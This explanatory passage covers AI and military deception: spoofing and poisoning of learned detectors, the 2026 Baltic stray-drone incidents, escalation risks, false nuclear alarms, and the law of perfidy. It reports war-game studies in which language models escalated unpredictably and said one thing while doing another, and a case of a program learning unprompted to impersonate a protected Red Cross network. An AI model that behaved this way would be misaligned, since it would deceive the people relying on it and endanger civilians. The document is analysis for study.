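Jacob Simpson made a similar case for Australia in a 2020 article for The Forge, a site run by the Australian Department of Defence. He considers systems that learn an enemy's normal behaviour and warn commanders when it changes. Nobody has real data from a future war, so such systems probably learn partly from simulations. Simpson suggests encouraging an opponent to base its simulations on false beliefs. Once a war has begun, an army that knew what level of activity triggers a warning could stay below it, or increase its activity so slowly that the system learns to treat the higher level as normal.

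This is the same stealthy attack, applied to a whole army's behaviour instead of a GPS position. One defence against the slow version is to compare current activity with a fixed record from years earlier as well as with last month's. But the fixed record would cause more false alarms as the other side's habits changed for innocent reasons.

Simpson's central goal is to make the enemy distrust its own system. He thinks a single successful deception might do this permanently. The research on false alarms suggests a weaker effect, since people rarely abandon an unreliable alarm completely.

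### Does AI favour the deceiver?

US military planners have long expected better sensors and computers to help those who search for targets more than those who hide them. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that AI may do the opposite through what they call "fog of war machines", software that plans decoys, false radio traffic and the placement of real equipment. A country can train this software on complete data about its own forces, while its opponent has to learn from noisy and incomplete observations, some of which the country has planted.

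In a generative adversarial network, one neural network makes fakes and another tries to detect them, so each improves in response to the other. The two authors suggest that the same method could produce realistic sensor signatures of military targets. A detector also needs genuine examples to learn from. A deceiver can spoil these by adding typical signs of fakery to real signals, so that the detector can no longer use those signs to tell real signals from fake ones.

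Adding more sensors may not prevent deception. Software that combines many sensors to track many targets has to use approximations, and Geist and Blumenthal say that its performance falls quickly in cluttered conditions. A deceiver can exploit the software's assumptions, and faster computers won't correct a wrong one. According to a review in Insight Turkey, Geist developed this argument about sensor fusion in a later book. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), a separate paper, raises the broader doubt that war may not provide the institutional conditions under which commercial AI succeeds.

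AI helps the searcher because a deceiver has to fool every sensor that might be watching, and AI can compare data from far more of them. *AI and ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) summarises the view of the scholars Lieber and Press that finding a hidden missile launcher once took luck or a well-placed spy, but increasingly takes only enough sensors and computing power. If a decoy has an 80% chance of passing each check, its chance of passing ten independent checks is about 11%.

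This reply holds only if the checks are independent. If one flaw in the fusion software lets the decoy through all ten, its chance of passing them all stays close to 80%. Critics of Lieber and Press also point out that hiders have historically adapted faster than their hunters.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that AI will have a uniform effect. AI could help states better infer an opponent's capabilities and intentions, but only if the algorithms are reliable and their data are not too biased. The Australian paper *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* similarly describes AI as very good at finding things but easy to fool.

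Both sides are probably right about different targets. Deceivers should do better where the searcher has few genuine examples of the target, as with a new weapon at the start of a war. Learned GPS classifiers have a similar problem with unfamiliar recordings. Searchers should do better where a target leaves physical traces for a long time and many kinds of sensor can observe them.

Geist, Blumenthal and Lonergan all argue mainly from principle and report no trials in which searchers and deceivers with similar AI compete. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), a RAND group that includes Geist, list hiding versus finding as one of four military competitions that AI could reshape. They call their assessment preliminary.

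### What speeds up the race or ends it

A change in tactics or equipment is worth making if it earns back its cost before the opponent adapts:

gain per day × days until the opponent adapts > cost of the change

If a deceiver makes a change that costs $1 million and is worth $50,000 a day, it has to work for more than 20 days to be profitable. A defender who can reliably respond in 10 days makes it a bad investment, so fast adaptation can discourage the deceiver's next move. But if the change costs only $100,000, it pays for itself in two days, and both sides have reason to keep adapting. Software updates can therefore lead both sides to adapt very quickly. Changes to satellites take much longer. Galileo's message authentication took about four years to go from test transmissions to an operational service.

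A deception that an opponent will learn to see through is worth saving for an important moment. In *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025), a simulated network defender used deception against an intruder who gradually adapted to it. Choosing the right deception at the right time raised the defender's total reward by at least 40%.

Both sides also adapt faster when they get feedback on what worked. Suppose jamming stops 80% of drones with an old antenna and 60% with a new one. Russia would need about 40 flights with each antenna to distinguish the difference from chance at two standard errors. At around 100 strike drones a day, that could take less than a day, provided Russia could tell which drones the jamming had stopped. Missile defence designers learn much more slowly because they get only occasional flight tests. A defender can try to deny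 the attacker accurate feedback, as Britain did when its double agents misreported where V-1s were landing, but flight paths and wreckage are hard to hide.

Keeping a detection threshold secret slows an attacker who would otherwise design a signal to stay just below it, but the attacker may still capture the equipment or work out the threshold by testing the system. Secrecy can also conflict with deterrence, since a defender that wants to discourage cheating has to announce its checks. The defender can have both by announcing how often it checks but not which signals it will choose. Similarly, the methods used in cryptography and physical watermarking can be public as long as the key or the random nudges stay secret.

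The law of armed conflict does little to slow this competition between deception and detection. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) discusses machines deceiving other machines and notes that military deception is legitimate, with generally narrow exceptions.

The arms race between deception and detection can end, at least for one kind of deception, when the defence relies on a physical or cryptographic limit that a better fake can't overcome. A spoofer can't sign a new Galileo message without the private key. A rebroadcast signal can't arrive before the original, and a light balloon decoy can't keep up with a heavy warhead once both enter the atmosphere.

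Once a baseline defense is in place, deceivers look for something it doesn't cover, for example by replaying signed messages instead of forging them. Ukraine faces the same problem when it sends false satellite signals to Russia's image-guided drones, which don't use satellite signals. It has to shoot these drones down instead, and it depends on imported missiles to do so.

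## When deception of autonomous systems widens a conflict

A jammed or spoofed drone can crash in a country that isn't fighting. This happened repeatedly around the Baltic Sea in 2026, when Ukrainian attack drones heading for Russian oil ports strayed into Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Finland. All four belong to NATO, whose members have agreed to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Each stray drone therefore carried some risk of escalation, in which a conflict intensifies or spreads, even if no one intends it.

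### The Baltic drone incidents of 2026

The drones' route passes close to NATO's borders, and Russian defences can disturb their navigation, according to Hallam's *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026). In late March, one hit the chimney of an Estonian power plant. By early April, four armed drones had come down in south-eastern Finland. Ukraine apologised, and Finnish police opened a criminal inquiry, the German broadcaster DW reported.

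The incident with the largest political effect came on 7 May, when drones crossed from Russia into Latvia and damaged four empty tanks at an oil depot in Rēzekne. Nobody was hurt. NATO jets patrolled the border, but their rules allowed them to fire only after identifying a target by sight and making sure firing wouldn't endanger civilians, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026).

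Latvia's defence minister, Andris Sprūds, resigned three days later, after Prime Minister Evika Siliņa said he had lost her trust. *Latvia's PM resigns in fallout over stray Ukrainian drones* (Hallam, 2026) reports that Siliņa resigned on 14 May, after her coalition partners withdrew. In *Latvia* (2026), the Polish research institute OSW attributes the government's collapse to months of quarrels within the coalition and calls the drone crash a catalyst.

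More alarms followed within days. On 15 May, Finland advised 1.8 million people in the Helsinki region to shelter. On 19 May, a Romanian jet shot down a drone over Estonia, the first such interception in the Baltic states since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The next day, the authorities told people in Vilnius to shelter for about an hour and moved Lithuania's president and prime minister to safety, according to *Residents of Lithuania's capital told to shelter amid drone alarm* (Dapkus, 2026).

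NATO jets shot down drones over Latvia in June and again on 14 August. On 11 November, at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states. Euronews' *‘A restless and difficult night’ in the Baltics* (2026) reports that jets tried twice to shoot one down over Lithuania and failed. Radar also picked up dozens of suspected weather balloons that night. Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026) reports that one of the shelter warnings covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000.

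On 27 November, another drone briefly entered Latvia. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that the armed forces sent up jets and an interceptor drone, but that the interceptor returned without identifying where the intruder came from.

### What investigators have established

Officials often blamed Russian electronic warfare before anyone had examined the wreckage. On 8 May, the Latvian ministry held Russia responsible for the depot strike but said in the same statement that the drones' origin was unconfirmed. On the day of the August shoot-down, the Latvian armed forces said without qualification that Russian electronic warfare had brought the drone into the country. Six days later, when they had the wreckage, they said in *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026) that the drone was Ukrainian and had come from Belarus, but that Russian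 interference was only the most likely cause.

The evidence differs a good deal between incidents:

| Incident | Established | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, March and April | Jamming and weather diverted four armed Ukrainian drones | Whether Russia meant them to reach Finland |
| Latvian depot, 7 May | The drones were Ukrainian, as Ukraine confirmed | Why they went there, and whether anyone steered them |
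| Helsinki alert, 15 May | No drone entered Finland | Whether Ukraine had programmed a wrong route |
| Latvia, 14 August | The drone was Ukrainian and came from Belarus | Whether interference diverted it |
| Estonia, 11 November | A drone arrived after crossing Lithuania and Latvia | Why it was there |

The firmest finding comes from Finland, where police and border guards attributed the spring drone crashes to strong jamming combined with the weather, according to *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* (Lehto, 2026). A drone that loses satellite navigation can drift a long way in the wind before it crashes. This is the best-investigated case, and it involved lost signals, with no finding of false ones.

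According to European Pravda's *Media* (2026), Ukraine warned Finland that it had accidentally directed armed drones towards the country, possibly because of an error in the programmed waypoints. The Helsinki alert may therefore have had nothing to do with Russia.

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted the drones that hit the depot. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, calls his statement the strongest public confirmation so far that Russia uses the tactic. But it comes from a government whose drones had just damaged a friendly country, so it needs support from other evidence. Lithuania has also accused Russia of steering drones into NATO airspace by spoofing, according to C4ISRNET's *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026).

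The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung thinks that claims of systematic Russian takeovers are probably exaggerated and that navigation errors from interference better explain most cases. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also said he did not believe Russia was trying to direct drones at his country.

Two clues are weak evidence of deliberate steering. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* notes that officials couldn't explain why both drones crashed in nearly the same place on 7 May. Deliberate steering could explain it, but so could the same interference, if both drones were flying the same route. Estonian World's *Estonia on drone alert after airspace breach* reports an official's view that drones flying crooked paths had probably met Russian countermeasures. That may be right, but it doesn't show where Russia wanted them to go.

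Few Ukrainian drones appear to stray into Estonia. *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 entries on 12 days, with six drones falling on Estonian territory. He said Ukraine had sent thousands of drones at nearby Russian targets in that time. If it sent at least 2,000, fewer than 2% strayed into Estonia. This rate fits occasional accidents better than a reliable Russian method of redirecting drones, although it doesn't rule out deliberate steering in a few cases.

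### How governments contained the incidents

None of the four governments treated a stray drone as a Ukrainian attack. Estonia accepted Ukraine's assurance that it had not planned routes through Estonian airspace, and Herem said the recovered parts gave no evidence to the contrary. Lithuania's public broadcaster, LRT (2026), reported that the country planned to invite Ukrainian specialists to advise on air defence. Latvia sent alerts to residents' phones and added sensors along its eastern border.

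Finland criticised Ukraine more sternly in public but acted cautiously in the air. When two drones entered its airspace on 3 May, it tracked them with jets and helicopters but didn't fire because they were too close to Russia. European Pravda's *Finnish defence minister condemns Ukrainian drones entering Finnish airspace* (2026) quotes the minister's demand that Ukraine plan its attacks to minimise the risk from Russian interference. Finnish prosecutors later closed the criminal cases.

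Russia gave a different account. On 19 May, its foreign intelligence service accused Latvia of letting Ukraine prepare drone launches from Latvian soil. The agency said that it knew the coordinates of Latvia's decision-making centres and that NATO membership would not protect the country, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia threatens Latvia over unfounded claims of Ukrainian drone launch plans*. The investigative outlet VSquare reported that some pro-Kremlin commentators argued that a drone launched from the Baltic states was in effect a NATO drone and a cause for war.

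The shoot-down over Estonia helped NATO answer the accusation that it was allowing the drone flights. The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Preparing 'Appropriate' Response* (2026) reports that NATO's commander in Europe, Alexus Grynkewich, pointed out that the alliance wouldn't be shooting drones down if it were letting them through. Destroying a friendly country's drone is harder to dismiss than a verbal denial. The Kremlin still said that its military was preparing a response.

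### How a misled machine can draw in another country

In all these cases, a machine did something its owner hadn't intended, and people in another country saw the result without seeing the cause. A radar track shows where a drone is going, but not whether someone chose the route, made a programming error or sent the drone a false signal.

What people already believe then strongly influences how they interpret the track. Suppose a Russian commander sees a drone arrive from Latvian airspace. A drone launched in Latvia would always produce this track. Suppose also that 5% of drones launched in Ukraine would stray and produce it too. The track then multiplies the odds of a Latvian launch by 20. A commander who initially put the chance of a Latvian launch at 1% should raise it to 17%. One who started at 20%, perhaps after weeks of accusations on television, would reach 83%.

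*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan and colleagues, 2008), a report from the US research organisation RAND, distinguishes three kinds of escalation. Deliberate escalation is intended. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts on purpose but doesn't realise that the other will see the action as crossing a line. Accidental escalation comes from something nobody meant to do, such as bombing the wrong target.

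The depot strike was accidental on Ukraine's part. Russia escalated deliberately if it steered the drones to the depot, and inadvertently if it jammed them to protect a port without considering Latvia. Latvia had to choose its response before it knew which Russia had done.

Barry Posen, a political scientist, showed in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) how a large conventional war could escalate towards nuclear use. Attacks on an enemy's radars and air defences, even if meant to help conventional bombers, could also expose the enemy's nuclear forces. The enemy might then fear losing those forces and prepare to use them. Spoofing could have a similar effect if it blinded sensors that a country uses for both conventional and nuclear warning.

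### Evidence from war games

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, describes a war game about a future confrontation in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. To signal resolve, players changed how much autonomy they gave their machines. The speed of those machines led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

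This supports the theory, but a war game is weak evidence about how often such escalation would happen. The designers chose the scenario and what the machines could do, and the players knew that nobody would die.

By contrast, in the wargames Erik Lin-Greenberg ran for *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national security professionals escalated less when an opponent shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. This may help to explain why Ukraine could apologise to Estonia after a NATO jet destroyed a Ukrainian drone. The finding applies less to cases where a drone kills people on the ground.

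More recent games have put AI models in charge. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models run simulated countries over 14 turns. All five showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases they chose nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used three newer models in simulated nuclear crises. The models often signalled one intention and acted on another, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all the games.

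Newer models have since surpassed these, and no government is known to let a language model decide whether to go to war. The games are still relevant to deception because a model that classifies a false signal as a threat might recommend a fast response to people with little time to question it.

### False alarms in nuclear early warning

Real early-warning systems have produced false alarms that could have had far worse results than a stray drone:

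- **November 1979.** Data from a training exercise got into the live US warning system, and screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.
- **June 1980.** A faulty computer chip made US displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the attack wasn't real.
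- **September 1983.** A Soviet satellite system reported five US missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. The cause was sunlight reflecting off clouds.
- **January 1995.** Russian radar detected a research rocket launched from Andøya, the Norwegian island that now hosts Jammertest. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was active before the rocket fell harmlessly into the sea.

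None of these alarms came from an adversary. They show that a false warning can reach the top of a government and that people can stop it there, usually with evidence from a separate source. A deceiver would try to remove that safeguard by making several sources agree. Petrov's reasoning would also have been less useful against an opponent who knew how many missiles he expected to see.

The record can't show how safe the systems were, because nobody would be counting the false alarms if one had caused a nuclear war.

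### When suspicion of deception adds to the danger

Leaders who expect deception can still misread a real attack, as Stalin did in 1941. Israel made a related mistake in 1973. Egypt had repeatedly moved troops up to the Suez Canal for exercises, and Israel had called up reservists that spring for an attack that didn't come. In October, Israeli intelligence thought Egypt was preparing for another exercise until shortly before the attack.

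Stray drones could have the same dulling effect, because after dozens of harmless incursions an air defence crew may assume that the next drone is also lost. In *Flash analysis*, Bajarūnas considers the possibility of a Russian attack on Baltic infrastructure with captured or copied Ukrainian drones, though he doesn't think one is imminent. The wreckage would look like that of a genuine stray, so people might blame Ukraine.

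Discovering a deception can also cause alarm. Armed forces often jam and mislead an enemy's sensors just before they attack, so a country that finds false tracks on its radar has reason to fear an attack. The deceiver may only have been testing the radar or hiding a spy plane. If the victim disperses its missiles as a precaution, the deceiver may interpret this as preparation for war.

Something similar may have happened in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet planners had long worried that an exercise could hide a real attack, and Soviet forces put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. A US intelligence review in 1990 concluded that the danger had been serious, though some historians think the review overstated it.

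### Does doubt make leaders more cautious?

Leaders who don't trust their sensors have a reason to wait. A government that knows GPS interference can send a friendly drone into its territory is less likely to mistake the drone for an attack. Doubt can also discourage a surprise attack, because a country that can't tell real missile launchers from decoys can't be confident of destroying all the real ones.

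The Baltic incidents fit this view. Governments knew about the interference and mostly looked for accidental explanations, even after a strike on their own infrastructure. Gulf Today's *Lithuanian lawmakers shelter, airport, train traffic suspended due to drone incursion* (2026) reports that NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the response over Estonia "calm, decisive and proportionate". Petrov, too, was cautious because he distrusted a new system.

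But waiting carried little risk in the Baltic, because the drones were few and slow, carried conventional explosives and came from a friendly country. By the logic of the alarm threshold, caution becomes harder when a country could lose its air defences or its ability to retaliate by waiting. Its leaders may then have to weigh doubt about whether an attack is real against doubt about whether any of their weapons will survive it. Leaders may also respond to unreliable sensors by authorising machines to fire early, which leaves them no time to exercise caution themselves.

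The optimistic view is therefore stronger for isolated drones than for a crisis between nuclear powers, where there is less time and a mistake could be irreversible.

### Ruses, perfidy and machines

The law of armed conflict allows most military deception. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. An inflatable tank is a ruse, and a false GPS signal that makes an enemy's drone miss is generally one too.

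Perfidy is different because it abuses the protection that the law gives to certain people and objects. A deceiver commits perfidy by leading an adversary to believe they are legally entitled to protection or legally obliged to give it, intending to betray that belief, and using it to kill, injure or capture. The standard example is pretending to surrender and then shooting. A separate rule forbids misuse of protected emblems such as the red cross, even if nobody is harmed.

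An armed drone that broadcast the identity of a medical aircraft to get past air defences would break the emblem rule if the identity counted as a protected signal, and it would probably be perfidy if the drone then killed someone. The case is harder if a computer held fire because of the broadcast and no person saw it. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) notes that some lawyers think perfidy covers only the deception of humans, since the treaty refers to "inviting the confidence of an adversary". The wording gives this argument some support, but accepting it would leave a large gap in the law if computers took over more decisions to fire. One could reply that the adversary is the armed force that relies on the computer.

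The ban on misusing emblems doesn't have this difficulty, because it doesn't matter who believes the false sign, or whether anyone does.

The Lieber Institute article also considers machines that learn to deceive without being instructed to. For example, a program defending a military network could detect that attackers avoid Red Cross computers and learn to disguise its own network as a Red Cross one. The article concludes that the operators' lack of intent would probably be no defence, because the emblem rule is absolute. Posing as a civilian network seems to be legal if the purpose is purely defensive. Lawyers disagree about posing as the enemy's network, which some think is unlawful only when it supports an attack.

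Designers can prevent some of this by giving the program a list of identities it must never imitate. The Red Cross is also testing a digital emblem with a cryptographic certificate that would be very hard for a program to forge.

These rules mainly concern deception between enemies, so they don't settle what Russia owes Latvia. A false signal may be a lawful ruse against a Ukrainian drone and still be a wrong against Latvia if Russia uses it to send an armed drone there. Intent would matter a great deal to that claim, but investigators have found it the hardest fact to establish. Just Security, a law and policy site, leaves open whether the damage was deliberate or a by-product of Russian defences.

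### Conditions that raise the risk, and measures against them

Frequency is one such condition. If each incident has a chance q of starting a serious clash, and incidents are independent, the chance of at least one clash in n incidents is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each incident had a one-in-a-thousand chance of widening the conflict, a figure invented for illustration, 39 incidents would carry a total risk of about 4%, and 300 would carry a risk of about 26%. Governments therefore have reason to reduce the number of incidents even if they have handled every one well for months.

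The other conditions call for different measures:

| Condition | Proposed measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drones fly close to a third country | Routes farther from the border, self-destruct systems | Longer flights, and a misled drone may not detect that it has strayed |
| Machines can fire before people understand the situation | Human confirmation | Too slow against some missiles |
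| Nobody knows who sent the drone or why | Shared sensor data and joint investigation | Slow, and may reveal military secrets |
| One side may see interference as the start of an attack | Hotlines and advance notice | The other side may not believe the message |
| Forces meet often without agreed rules | Incident agreements | Hard to negotiate during a war |

Estonia and Ukraine have discussed self-destruct systems and different flight paths, according to Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones* (2026). A self-destruct system that relies on GPS won't destroy a drone over Latvia if a spoofer makes the drone calculate that it is still over Russia. An operator could send the self-destruct command instead, but jamming may block it. Matching the ground to stored images, one of the fallbacks available after an alarm, would give the system a position that a GPS spoofer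 can't change.

The rule that pilots must confirm a target by sight before firing makes them less likely to shoot down an airliner, but it may also let an armed drone through. After the depot strike, Sprūds said that drones must be shot down. Herem estimates that keeping enough air defence crews ready all year would take more than 1,000 people in Estonia alone. The country's radars also detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

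The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1972 on rules for encounters between their navies. Their 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities is more relevant here because it covered accidental entry into the other side's territory and harmful interference with command networks. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). It could set out how such systems should behave near one another and how to tell the other side about a malfunction.

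The difficulty with any such agreement is that a deceiver can also claim a malfunction. Records that investigators can check, such as a drone's planned route and navigation log, would make the claim more believable. But Latvia withheld even the model of the drone shot down in August, to avoid harming Ukraine's operations. A trusted third party could examine such records privately and publish only its conclusion.

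Bajarūnas calls for rapid attribution after an attack. In August, Latvia took six days to confirm whose drone it was, and Finland took more than five months to explain the spring crashes. A government can't leave the public without an account for that long, but it can first announce where the drone came from and leave the cause open until investigators have examined the wreckage.
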